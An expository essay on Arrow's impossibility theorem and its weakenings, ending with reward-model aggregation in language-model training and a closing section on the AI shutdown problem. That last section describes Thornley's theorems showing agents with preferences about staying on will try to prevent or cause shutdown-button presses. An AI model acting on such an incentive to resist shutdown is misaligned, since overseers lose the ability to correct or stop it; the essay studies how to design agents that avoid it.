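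In *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics*, Eastaugh looked at what the proofs use and found a domain condition weaker than unrestricted domain. Roughly, if we divide the voters into a few permitted groups and choose a ranking for each group, some profile must give every group its chosen ranking. For an infinite electorate, this condition is much weaker than unrestricted domain. A countable list of profiles can satisfy it, while earlier weakenings still required uncountably many.

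### The same proof with ultrafilters

We can trace the axioms in more detail by listing all the decisive groups. The list has four properties, each of which follows from particular axioms. The last three also need the domain to contain the profile shown.

| Property of the list | Profile | Axioms |
|---|---|---|
| It contains the whole electorate but not the empty group | Everyone prefers A to B | Pareto |
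| If it contains G, it contains every larger group that includes G | G: ABC; added members: BAC; everyone else: BCA | Pareto, IIA, strict transitivity |
| If it contains two groups, it contains their overlap | Both groups: CAB; first only: ABC; second only: BCA; neither: BAC | IIA, strict transitivity |
| Of any group G and its complement, it contains at least one | G: BCA; everyone else: ABC | Pareto, IIA, completeness, transitivity across ties |

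To show that the overlap of two decisive groups is also decisive, the proof uses a case where the first group prefers A to B, the second prefers C to A, and everyone outside each group has the opposite preference. Society therefore prefers A to B and C to A, so by transitivity it prefers C to B. Only the voters in both groups prefer C to B, so they are decisive.

For the complement, everyone prefers B to C, so society does too. If society also prefers B to A, G has prevailed. If not, by completeness society ranks A at least as high as B and therefore above C, so the complement has prevailed.

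Mathematicians call a family of groups with the first three properties a filter, and one with all four an ultrafilter. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* explains that these definitions are meant to make precise when a group is "large", so that society prefers A to B when a large group does. Shrinking follows from the last two properties. If we divide a decisive group G into G1 and G2, and G1 isn't decisive, then its complement is. That complement overlaps G in exactly G2, so G2 is decisive.

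The simplest kind of ultrafilter consists of every group that contains one particular voter. A finite electorate has no other kind, because the overlap of all the ultrafilter's groups is also in the ultrafilter. If that overlap had two or more members, a smaller group within it would be in the ultrafilter too, which is impossible because every group must contain the whole overlap. In 1972, Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann used ultrafilters to prove a more general theorem that doesn't assume a finite electorate. Given at least three options and all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, the decisive groups always form an ultrafilter, and it is of the simplest kind exactly when the rule has a dictator.

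The list of decisive groups doesn't fully determine the rule, because it doesn't specify what happens when some voters are indifferent. *Arrovian juntas* therefore also records, for each set of voters who might be indifferent between two options, which of the remaining voters decide.

### Infinitely many voters

Only the last step of the proof uses the assumption that there are finitely many voters. With infinitely many voters, the decisive groups still form an ultrafilter, but we can keep shrinking them forever without reaching a single voter. The decisive groups in Fishburn's theorem form an ultrafilter of this kind.

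Eastaugh proves that if a rule for a countable electorate satisfies the other conditions and has no dictator, society must follow any preference shared by all but finitely many voters. Such a rule therefore gives no finite group any special power.

The result is still hard to call democratic. If we divide an infinite electorate into any finite number of groups, exactly one of them is decisive. Kirman and Sondermann's title refers to "invisible dictators".

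Infinite electorates are less far-fetched under an interpretation that *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2023) attributes to Mihara. A finite number of people have preferences that depend on which of infinitely many future states comes about, and each person in each state counts as a separate voter. But if we group these voters by person, one person's group is decisive. Society prefers A to B whenever that person prefers A to B in every state, so the people gain little from the infinite electorate.

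### Oligarchy and vetoes

Only the fourth property in the list requires completeness and transitivity across ties. If we give up either, the decisive groups still form a filter. In a finite electorate, the voters who belong to every decisive group then form the smallest decisive group, which may have more than one member.

Each member of this smallest group has a veto. Suppose one of them prefers A to B but society prefers B to A. If nobody is indifferent, the voters who prefer B to A have prevailed against everyone else, so by spreading they are decisive. But that is impossible, because every decisive group contains the member who objected. (With a third option, the argument also covers voters who are indifferent.)

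When the oligarchy's members disagree, what society does depends on which condition we gave up. If its ranking must be complete but only its strict preferences must be transitive (quasi-transitivity), society has to declare a tie. This is the oligarchy theorem in Gibbard's *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014). He calls the system a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the rule that let any member of the old Polish parliament block a decision.

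If we keep full transitivity and give up completeness, society has to leave the two options, A and B, unranked. Suppose it ranked them as tied although some member of the smallest group preferred B to A. Suppose also that everyone ranks C just below B. Society then prefers B to C by Pareto, and since A and B are tied, it prefers A to C by transitivity. But the member prefers C to A and can veto society's preference for A over C, so A and B cannot be tied. John Weymark published this version of the oligarchy theorem in 1984.

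Giving up completeness distributes power among voters in much the same way as giving up the transitivity of indifference. Under the rule that ranks one option above another only when all voters agree, the smallest decisive group includes everyone.

We can weaken transitivity further and require only that strict social preferences contain no cycles (acyclicity). The spreading step then fails too, because society may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Whether anyone must have a veto depends on the numbers of voters and options.

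One rule for four voters and three options has society prefer one option to another if at least three voters do, and otherwise declares a tie. A cycle would need three voters for each of its three links, or nine supporting preferences. Each voter can support at most two of the links, so four voters can supply only eight, and there are no cycles. The rule also satisfies Pareto and IIA, and nobody has a veto.

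A fourth option brings the problem back. If the voters rank the options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three votes to one.

More generally, suppose there are at least as many options as voters. If no voter belonged to every decisive group, each voter would be missing from at least one. Arranging the rankings as in the example would then produce a cycle, with each of these groups forcing one link. So acyclicity requires some voter to belong to every decisive group. That voter has an outright veto if the rule also treats all options alike and never responds to extra support for an option by ranking it lower. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb published a veto theorem of this kind in 1977.

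*Computability of simple games* (2007) refers to a close connection between the rationality of social preferences and prefilters, which are families of groups in which any finite number of the groups share a member. A prefilter need not contain the group of shared members, so the voters who belong to every decisive group may be able to block proposals but not pass them.

### Doing without Pareto

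Wilson's theorem shows that replacing Pareto with the much weaker citizens' sovereignty adds only reversed dictatorships and universal ties to the possible rules. Chatterjee and Sen say this is surprising because Pareto looks crucial. In the table of uses, every move in the spreading step relies on it.

The reason is easier to see if society never declares ties. Suppose that, for some pair A and B, society prefers A to B whenever everyone does. By citizens' sovereignty, there is a profile in which society prefers B to a third option C. If everyone moves A to the top of their ranking in that profile, society still prefers B to C by IIA and now prefers A to B, so it prefers A to C by transitivity. Everyone now prefers A to C, so by IIA society respects unanimity on that pair too.

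If we start instead from a profile in which society prefers C to A and move B to the bottom of every ranking, the same reasoning shows that society respects unanimity for C over B. Repeating the two moves extends this to every pair. So if society respects unanimity on even one pair, it satisfies Pareto, and by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator. If it respects unanimity on no pair, then whenever everyone agrees on how to rank a pair, society ranks it the opposite way. Reversing each step of Arrow's proof then shows that there is a voter whose preferences society always reverses.

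The proof uses Pareto often, but most of what Pareto contributes would follow without assuming it. Citizens' sovereignty, IIA and transitivity together imply either Pareto or its reverse, unless society always ranks all alternatives as tied. How often a proof uses an axiom is therefore a poor guide to how much the impossibility depends on it.

### A different proof gives a different trace

Geanakoplos (2005) does not use decisive groups in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. His first proof begins with the lemma that if every voter ranks B first or last, then society also ranks B first or last, even if the voters are evenly divided.

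Suppose the lemma were false. By completeness, society would rank some option A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as some option C. Let every voter move C above A. This doesn't change anyone's ranking of B against A or C, because B is at one end of every ranking. By IIA, society still ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, so by transitivity it ranks A at least as high as C. But everyone now prefers C to A, which contradicts Pareto.

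The next step starts with every voter ranking B last, so society does too. The voters then move B to the top one at a time, and by the end society must rank B first. The lemma rules out any position in between, so some voter's move takes B from the bottom of the social ranking straight to the top.

This voter is a dictator over A and C. Let her rank the options ABC, and let everyone else keep B where they had it when she moved it and rank A and C as they like. Everyone then ranks A against B as they did just before her move, when society ranked B last, so society prefers A to B. Everyone ranks B against C as they did just after her move, when society ranked B first, so society prefers B to C. By transitivity, society prefers A to C.

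Repeating the argument with C in place of B yields a voter who dictates over A and B. It must be the same voter, because her move changed society's ranking of A and B. So she dictates over every pair.

| | Decisive groups | Geanakoplos's first proof |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity across ties | Only when groups shrink | In the opening lemma |
| Pareto | Every time power spreads to a new pair | In the lemma and when everyone agrees about B, but not when power extends to A and C |
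| Finitely many voters | Only at the end | As soon as voters start moving B |

We learn different things from the two traces about what happens when we weaken an axiom. Suppose indifference needn't be transitive, and society declares a tie unless everyone agrees. If half the voters put B first and half put it last, society ties B with everything, so the opening lemma of Geanakoplos's proof is false. The rest of the proof relies on that lemma, so we can't use it to see that an oligarchy remains. His proof also moves voters one at a time, which may never get through an infinite electorate. The proof by decisive groups is longer, but more of it still holds after these changes, so it is the better one to trace if we want to know what weaker axioms allow.

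A trace can also depend on how we represent the objects in the proof. Nipkow's *Social Choice Theory in HOL* describes machine-checked versions of two of Geanakoplos's proofs. In one, a preference assigns a number to each option, and moving an option to the top means giving it a number higher than the current maximum. This step assumes there are finitely many options, since otherwise there might not be a maximum.

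In the other version, Nipkow represented preferences as relations and found the assumption unnecessary. But he then had to show that every set of options, however large, has a strict ranking. For this he used the well-ordering theorem, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice, and remarked that it might be overkill. A reader listing the assumptions would therefore get a different list from each version.

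Annotating each case separately can also expose gaps. Another of Geanakoplos's proofs uses a lemma that if voters divide over one pair of options exactly as they do over another, society decides both pairs the same way. Nipkow found that the published proof omitted some cases in which the pairs share an option, such as A against B and B against C. He supplied the missing argument, so the theorem still holds.

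Some assumptions don't show up in either trace because every line presupposes them. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, attributes Arrow's result chiefly to the combination of independence and what he calls fixity. Fixity means that society's choice comes from a social preference relation that doesn't depend on which options are available. Both proofs are about such a relation throughout, so neither has a step we could label "fixity". We would find it by asking what the rule outputs.

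### What reverse mathematics adds

A proof can use an assumption that the theorem doesn't need, so to show that the theorem needs it, we have to consider every possible proof. Reverse mathematics is a branch of logic that does this for background assumptions about which sets exist. Logicians prove a theorem from a weak base theory plus a further axiom, then try to derive the axiom from the base theory plus the theorem. If both derivations succeed, no proof of the theorem can avoid assuming something at least as strong as the axiom.

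This method can show whether the impossibility depends on some questionable piece of mathematics, and Arrow's theorem does not. It can't show whether IIA or completeness is responsible, because Arrow's conditions stay inside the statement of the theorem. Eastaugh shows that the theorem is provable in the usual base theory, RCA₀, which roughly corresponds to mathematics a computer could carry out. It is even provable in primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory of whole numbers that doesn't mention infinite sets. He conjectures that a still weaker theory is enough.

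Fishburn's theorem needs stronger axioms. In standard set theory without the axiom of choice, it is equivalent to the weak form of that axiom mentioned earlier, which says that every infinite set has an ultrafilter that isn't built around a single member. For countable societies, with countably many voters, groups and profiles, Eastaugh shows that the theorem is equivalent to arithmetical comprehension. This axiom is much weaker than the axiom of choice and is also equivalent to some standard theorems of calculus, but it implies that there are sets no computer can compute.

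One of Eastaugh's examples shows where these sets come from. Suppose the voters are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. For any computer program, we can let voter n prefer A to B if the program has stopped before step n, and B to A otherwise. If the program stops, all but finitely many voters prefer A, so a rule without a dictator must put A first. If it never stops, everyone prefers B, so by Pareto the rule must put B first. We could therefore tell from the social ranking whether the program stops, which Alan Turing proved no computer can work out for every program.

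Eastaugh also describes an infinite society that doesn't have this problem. Its only permitted groups are finite groups and groups that leave out finitely many voters, encoded so that a computer can tell which is which. A computer can then carry out a rule without a dictator by following whatever all but finitely many voters prefer. Mihara proved that no computer could carry out such a rule in a society that permits every group whose membership a computer can decide.

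## Weakening an axiom by degrees: Arrow's independence condition

Deleting an axiom is a crude test because it doesn't show how much of the axiom the impossibility depends on. If we delete Arrow's independence condition (IIA), the remaining conditions allow the Borda count. They also allow a rule that adopts voter 1's ranking if voter 1 puts A first, and voter 2's ranking otherwise. We want to know how little of IIA we can give up and still get a rule worth having.

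To find out which part of an axiom an impossibility theorem depends on, we can replace the axiom with weaker and weaker versions. As long as the impossibility still holds, it doesn't depend on what the weaker version leaves out. Once it no longer holds, we know that the difference between that version and the previous one matters.

Suppose no voter changes their ranking of A against B, but some voters change where they rank other options. Each condition below limits how society's ranking of A and B can change.

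| Condition | Society's ranking of A and B |
|---|---|
| IIA | Must stay the same |
| Triple independence | Must stay the same if, for some third option C, nobody changes their ranking of A, B and C |
| Coherent IIA | If A defeats B, A must still do so unless there are new or stronger majority cycles involving both |
| Weak independence | May change to or from a tie, but can't reverse |
| Modified IIA | Must stay the same if each voter also keeps the same number of options between A and B |

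Julian Blau showed in 1971 that triple independence, which looks weaker than IIA, is equivalent to it when there are four or more options and voters can have any preferences. If each voter ranks A against B the same way in two profiles, we can build a third profile in which each voter ranks A, B and C as in the first, and A, B and D as in the second. Under triple independence, society ranks A and B the same way in the first and third profiles, and in the second and third. Society therefore ranks A and B the same way in the first and second profiles, as IIA requires.

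### Allowing ties but not reversals

In *Twitching Weak Dictators* (1987), Baigent writes that economists who relaxed Arrow's requirement of a transitive social preference had found vetoers and oligarchies instead of dictators, and had almost always kept independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Baigent kept the full social ranking and weakened IIA instead, using a condition that Donald Campbell had introduced in 1976. Under this weak independence condition, if society strictly prefers A to B in one profile, it can't strictly prefer B to A in another profile where each person ranks A and B as they did in the first.

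Weakening independence in this way gains very little. Baigent's theorem is that any rule satisfying weak independence and Pareto, and always producing a complete and transitive social ranking, has a weak dictator, a person whose strict preferences society never reverses. If that person ranks no options as tied, society's ranking must match theirs, except that some neighbouring options may be tied.

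Baigent stated the theorem for three or more options, but Campbell and Kelly showed in 2000 that it needs at least four. One counterexample with three options is a rule for an odd number of voters who don't report ties. It uses the majority ranking if there is no cycle, and otherwise ranks all the options as tied. Any strict social preference agrees with the majority, so the rule never reverses a pair. It also satisfies Pareto. If everyone prefers A to B, a cycle would need one majority with the ranking ABC and another with the ranking CAB, which is impossible because any two majorities share a voter. With at least three voters, nobody is a weak dictator, because any voter can be outvoted.

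With four options, this rule can violate Pareto. Suppose three voters rank the options ABCD, CDAB and DABC. Everyone prefers A to B, but A beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so the rule ties all four.

The rule still never ranks B above A when everyone prefers A. If we require only that, we can avoid a weak dictator with any number of options. Coban and Sanver's *Social Choice without the Pareto Principle under Weak Independence* proves more generally that weakening independence and Pareto together allows a fairly rich class of rules that don't concentrate power in one person. Our example isn't an attractive one, since a cycle among three unpopular candidates would tie them with everybody's favourite.

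### Suspending a verdict when majorities conflict

In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit let other options affect the comparison between two options only when majority preferences become less coherent. Suppose that of nine voters, four rank the options ABC, three BCA and two CAB. A beats B by a margin of 3, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 1. Their method, Split Cycle, discards every win that has the smallest margin in a majority cycle and counts the rest as defeats. Here it discards C's win over A, so A is undefeated.

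Now suppose everyone moves B to the bottom. C still beats A by 1, but there is no longer a cycle, so C defeats A. Nobody has changed their ranking of A against C, so this violates IIA. Coherent IIA allows the difference because only the first election has a cycle involving A and C.

Coherent IIA also rules out reversals, so by Baigent's theorem, any voting rule for four or more options that satisfies it and Pareto and produces a full ranking has a weak dictator. Split Cycle avoids this by not producing a full ranking. In the first election, A defeats B and B defeats C, but A doesn't defeat C. Giving up the full ranking wouldn't be enough under the original IIA, because the veto theorems in the previous section apply even when the only requirement on defeats is that they contain no cycles.

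Holliday and Pacuit prove that Split Cycle declares the most defeats of any method satisfying Coherent IIA and five more familiar axioms. It may still leave several candidates undefeated, and then a tiebreaker has to choose between them. Coherent IIA is hard to justify to someone who doesn't already think majority comparisons should decide elections, because its only exception is for majority cycles.

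### Letting the gap between two options count

Maskin's modified IIA allows reversals only when some voter changes the number of options between A and B. *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests calling it "middle IIA". Maskin (2020) had already proposed a version with the same aims in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition*, to prevent vote-splitting while letting results reflect how strongly people feel.

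The number of options a voter ranks between A and B is evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. Suppose a voter would get 10 units of satisfaction from one option, 6 from another and 1 from a third, but we don't know which is which. If the voter ranks C between A and B, the gap between A and B is 9. Otherwise it is 4 or 5. Maskin proves that the expected gap is larger when C is in between, provided our uncertainty treats the options symmetrically. We can't infer anything similar from whether C is above both or below both, and a rule that satisfies modified IIA can't use that to rank A against B.

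*A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (Maskin, 2024) illustrates vote-splitting with an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 35% rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump. Under plurality rule Trump wins, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters move Rubio to the bottom, Kasich wins. No voter ranks Rubio between the other two in either case, so modified IIA requires the same result for Kasich against Trump in both, and plurality rule violates it.

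Maskin's main theorem is that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified IIA and six other axioms. For each axiom, some rule violates it but satisfies all the others.

| Axiom | What it requires | Rule that violates only this axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Voters can have any strict rankings | Majority rule |
| Modified IIA | As above | Runoff voting |
| Anonymity | Swapping voters' ballots changes nothing | Borda count with some voters' points weighted more heavily |
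| Neutrality | Relabelling the options relabels the result | Borda count with extra points for a favoured option |
| Positive responsiveness | If A rises against B on some ballots, A doesn't fall against B socially, and any tie between them breaks in A's favour | Tie everything |
| Ranking consistency | If separate groups would each produce the same ranking without ties, its top option also comes top when they vote together | A rule devised by Gabriel Gendler |
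| Continuity | A strict social preference survives any small enough change in the share of voters with each ranking | Borda count, except for one profile and its permutations |

The theorem also assumes that the social ranking is complete and transitive, and that there is a continuum of voters, so that any fraction of the electorate can have any ranking. Pareto and non-dictatorship aren't on the list because they follow from the other axioms.

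We can see how the axioms lead to the Borda count when voters have only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Suppose a third of them have each, and society prefers A to B. Relabel A as B, B as C and C as A. The ballots are the same as before apart from who cast them, so by neutrality and anonymity society must also prefer B to C and C to A. That is a cycle, so A and B must tie. (The same argument rules out a preference for B.)

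A is one place above B in both ABC and CAB, so modified IIA lets us move voters between those two rankings without breaking the tie between A and B. Positive responsiveness then puts A ahead of B exactly when fewer than a third of voters rank them BCA. The Borda count gives the same result, because each BCA voter gives B a lead of 2 points and every other voter gives A a lead of 1.

Ranking consistency is more important when voters can rank three options in any order. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three options that are far from the Borda count but satisfy modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and Pareto. The table shows one of these rules. Suppose four of ten voters put A two places above B, four put B one place above A, and two put B two places above A. The Borda count ties A and B, but Gendler's rule puts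 A ahead.

With four or more options and any finite number of voters, Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that the only rules satisfying unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity and neutrality are the Borda count, its reverse and the rule that ties everything. Adding Pareto leaves only the Borda count. This result therefore doesn't require ranking consistency, continuity or a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, also extend Maskin's result to finite electorates, but they add an axiom that the outcome shouldn't be too sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences.

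If we insist on a full ranking, the ban on reversals is the part of IIA mostly responsible for the impossibility. Keeping only that ban still gives us a weak dictator, at least with four options. If we allow reversals when the gaps change, we can have a rule that treats every voter equally.

### Objections to modified IIA

The Borda count is still open to a kind of spoiler. Suppose three voters rank the options ABC and two rank them BAC. A wins by 8 points to 7. B's supporters then nominate D, a slightly worse version of B, which everyone ranks just below B. The rankings become ABDC and BDAC, and B wins by 12 points to 11.

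Modified IIA allows this because D is now between B and A for two voters. Maskin defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the result when some voters move them from the bottom to the top. Nobody puts D first, so he can say that D isn't a spoiler. But Holliday and colleagues use a broader test, which says that a candidate who would win without a newcomer, and who beats the newcomer head-to-head, should still win when the newcomer enters. A meets both conditions but loses when D enters.

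The example also weakens the argument about intensity. B's supporters don't dislike A any more than before. They rank D between B and A only because D resembles B, so we can no longer treat the options symmetrically. Maskin's reply to this kind of worry is that society chooses a voting rule before it knows what the options will be. That justifies symmetry if the options arrive by chance, but not if people can nominate options to exploit the rule.

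The Borda count also compares one voter's gap with another's, so one person who puts A two places above B exactly cancels two people who put B one place above A. Maskin points out that these comparisons between people appear in none of his axioms but follow from the axioms together. The weighted Borda count shows that anonymity is essential to treating voters' gaps equally. Without it, one voter's gaps could count twice as much as another's. Equal weights are fair in that every voter has the same influence, but they don't show that equal gaps matter equally to those voters.

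### Sen's argument about missing information

IIA has two effects that are easy to confuse. It prevents society from using information about other options when ranking A and B. Combined with the assumption that voters submit only rankings, it also removes any information about how strongly voters prefer A to B, or whether one voter has more at stake than another.

Amartya Sen argued that Arrow's result is largely due to this lack of information. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he replaced each voter's ranking with a utility function $u_i$, which gives a number to each option. IIA then means that society's ranking of $x$ and $y$ can depend only on the numbers voters give to $x$ and $y$.

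Measuring intensity isn't enough on its own to avoid the impossibility. Suppose we can measure each person's utility but can't compare it between people. Then, for each person separately, we can choose any zero point and unit, so the function

$$v_i(x) = a_i u_i(x) + b_i, \qquad a_i > 0,$$

contains the same information as $u_i$. One voter gives $x$ and $y$ utilities of 9 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 1. We can rescale both pairs to 1 and 0, so the difference between a strong and a slight preference disappears. A third option could provide a fixed point for measuring the gap, but IIA doesn't let us use it. We are left with only the order of $x$ and $y$, and Arrow's theorem still applies.

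We can keep IIA if we stop relying only on each person's ranking of the options and also compare utility between people. If we can compare one person's gains with another's losses, society can rank options by total utility. If we can compare only how well off people are, it can rank options by how well the worst-off person does. Both rules satisfy Pareto, produce a full ranking, have no dictator, and compare any two options using only people's utilities for those two.

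The strength of a preference is hard to measure. Maskin notes that we can check whether somebody prefers $x$ to $y$ by offering them the choice, but we have no similar test for how strongly they prefer it. Choices between lotteries give us numbers, but these reflect attitudes to risk, which aren't the same as intensity. People would also have a reason to exaggerate, even with only two options. These objections are strong against asking voters for utilities in an election, but weaker when a government compares policies and can see that one group would lose a little money while another would go hungry.

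### Rival verdicts

James Buchanan blamed the requirement of a social ranking for the impossibility. He even saw an advantage in majority cycles, because they stop any one majority from getting its way permanently.

Weakening this requirement while keeping IIA leads to vetoes and oligarchies. But Buchanan's criticism doesn't depend on IIA, and Holliday and colleagues give an example that supports his criticism. A rational person who picks B from A, B and C should still be willing to pick B if C becomes unavailable. Suppose three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Equal treatment requires a three-way tie, so B is among the winners. If C drops out, B should remain a winner, but two of the three voters prefer A to B. This principle of individual choice therefore conflicts with majority voting on two options, even without assuming IIA.

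Duncan Black's result about majority voting with single-peaked preferences suggests that unrestricted domain is the assumption responsible for Arrow's impossibility. Le Breton and Weymark add that, with an odd number of voters, the top option is the median of the voters' favourite points. The group then gets a moderate result without giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

Under a different restriction, where voters have only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the Borda count satisfies the full version of IIA but majority voting can cycle. Anyone who prefers A to B puts them next to each other, and anyone who prefers B to A puts C in between, so the order of the pair determines the gap between them. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) identifies all the non-dictatorial domains on which the Borda count satisfies IIA. How far we can rely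 on Black's solution therefore depends on how much we know about voters' rankings. According to *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, researchers have found majority cycles in some large elections, but there is too little evidence to know how common they are.

Defenders of IIA can point to the example with option D. If the ranking of A and B can depend on other options, whoever decides which options go on the ballot can influence that ranking. IIA also saves work, because a committee choosing between two candidates needn't ask anyone about a third. Maskin himself calls the case against spoilers compelling and objects only that IIA is stronger than necessary to rule them out.

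IIA still seems the best of Arrow's conditions to relax when people can submit only rankings and the group needs a full ranking. Relaxing it gives us a usable rule that treats voters equally, whereas keeping it and relaxing the requirements on the social ranking tends to give us vetoes. But Buchanan's diagnosis looks better if the group needs only a winner, because requiring a full ranking is then excessive, and Sen's looks better if the group has good evidence about people's welfare.

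### Rules that almost satisfy the conditions

A rule that produced a cycle only once in a million elections might be good enough in practice. Gil Kalai showed in 2002 that, under certain assumptions, any such rule is close to a dictatorship.

Suppose there are three options and each voter picks one of the six strict rankings at random, independently and with equal probability. Society uses the same two-option rule for each pair, based only on votes about that pair, and the rule treats the two options alike. So it satisfies IIA and the only question is how often it cycles. Write each vote as $+1$ or $-1$. We can express any such rule as a sum of terms, each of which multiplies together the votes of some group of voters and a fixed coefficient. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Let $w_k$ be the part of that total that comes from groups of $k$ voters. Then

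$$\Pr(\text{no cycle}) = \frac34 + \frac{w_1}{4} + \frac{w_3}{36} + \frac{w_5}{324} + \cdots$$

The even terms vanish because the rule treats the options alike. A dictatorship has $w_1 = 1$, so it never cycles. For majority voting in a very large electorate, $w_1$ is about 0.64, and the formula gives about a 91.2% chance of avoiding a cycle.

If the probability of a cycle is $\varepsilon$, the formula implies that $w_1$ is at least $1 - \tfrac92\varepsilon$. When $w_1$ is exactly 1, the rule either follows or reverses a single voter. A theorem by Ehud Friedgut, Kalai and Assaf Naor shows that when $w_1$ is close to 1, the rule agrees with such a rule in almost every profile, so a rule that rarely cycles is nearly a dictatorship or a reversed one.

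Elchanan Mossel later removed the assumption that the rule treats options alike, and extended the result to more than three options. If a rule satisfies IIA and cycles rarely enough, it gives the same result in almost every profile as a rule that satisfies IIA and never cycles. The rules that never cycle are the ones in Mossel's classification, with their fixed blocks and dictators. How rare the cycles have to be doesn't depend on the number of voters, so the result also holds for large electorates.

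Mossel's original bound was extremely small, and Nathan Keller improved it for three options. He showed that if a rule differs from every dictatorship and from every rule that violates unanimity in at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of profiles, it must cycle with probability at least a constant times $\varepsilon^3$, and that this bound is nearly the best possible. Since $\varepsilon^3$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, a rule moderately far from dictatorship can still cycle quite rarely.

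These theorems require IIA to hold exactly and allow small violations of transitivity, so they don't conflict with Campbell and Kelly's finding that relaxing IIA slightly can allow rules that are far from dictatorial. They also assume that voters choose rankings at random, so they don't apply when preferences are single-peaked.

### Training language models on many people's preferences

Developers often train language models by asking people which of two responses is better. They use their answers to fit a reward model, which scores each response, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model combines people's preferences into a single ranking even when people disagree, which is a version of Arrow's problem.

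In *Distributional Preference Learning*, published in 2024, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that the standard method implicitly uses the Borda count. We can derive this in a simple case where people compare every pair of responses equally often. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of people who prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and let $r_i$ be the score of response $i$. The usual statistical model chooses scores so that, for every $i$,

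$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}.$$

The left side is larger for responses with higher scores. The right side is the average number of other responses that people rank below $i$, or its average Borda points. The scores therefore put the responses in Borda order. This method keeps a full ranking and relaxes IIA. The paper recommends estimating a distribution of scores for each response, so that developers can see where people disagree.

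The standard method follows the Borda count, so near-copies can cause the same trouble as option D did in our example. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang show that adding near-duplicate responses to the training data can significantly change the scores that the standard method learns. Their method prevents this by giving less weight to responses that resemble many others. It also relaxes IIA, but keeps the part that limits the effect of near-copies.

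*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) considers reward models that must score each response by a weighted sum of its features. Under this restriction, the standard method can violate Pareto by ranking a response above one that everyone prefers to it. The paper proposes a method based on head-to-head majorities that guarantees Pareto. This method gives up IIA, because a response's position depends on how it does against all the others. It also gives up unrestricted domain, because it assumes that each person's preferences come from a weighted sum of the same features.

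*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) instead relaxes the requirement of a social ranking. Its method assigns probabilities to the responses so that no alternative would beat the resulting lottery by a majority on average. If equal numbers of people rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB, each response gets a probability of one third. The model then has no single best answer, and a user who asks the same question twice may get different responses.

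## Completeness in theorems about AI agents that resist shutdown

An AI agent that is pursuing a goal can't usually achieve it after shutting down. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent capable enough to interfere with its own off switch may therefore have a reason to do so. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that:

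- shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button;
- doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Nate Soares and colleagues posed the problem in 2015 and showed that agents that maximise expected utility often have an incentive to tamper with the shutdown button. Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of agents and states each condition separately, so that engineers can look for one that an agent could violate. We can be sure that an agent won't tamper with the button only if we are sure that it violates at least one condition.

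### The three theorems

A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and a lottery assigns probabilities to trajectories. As in Arrow's theorem, an agent that weakly prefers each of two options to the other is indifferent between them. If it weakly prefers neither to the other, it has a preferential gap between them.

We can tell indifference from a preferential gap by slightly improving one of the options. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. Suppose we add chocolate chips, which they like, to the mint. If they were indifferent, they will now prefer the mint to the pistachio. If they had a preferential gap, they may still have no preference.

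The First Theorem is about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent humans from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the agent puts the probability of a press at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 for these three options, respectively, and its choice affects nothing else. According to the theorem, an agent that prefers to stay on will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers to shut down will reliably try to cause one.

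The Second Theorem gives conditions under which an agent will often have one of these preferences. If the agent lacks a preference between lotteries X and Y, it also ranks above Y anything it ranks above X, and below Y anything it ranks below X.

According to the Third Theorem, an agent that is willing to wait for a larger gain is sometimes also willing to give something up now to control whether it shuts down later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

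| Condition | What it requires | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Preferences between two lotteries don't depend on what else is available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transitivity | As in Arrow's theorem, but for lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | There are no preferential gaps | | Yes | Yes |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would choose at the next timestep, and evaluates its present actions accordingly | Yes | | |
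| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Trajectories that differ only in whether the agent tampered with the button are equally good | Yes | | |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference | Yes | | |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y | Yes | | |
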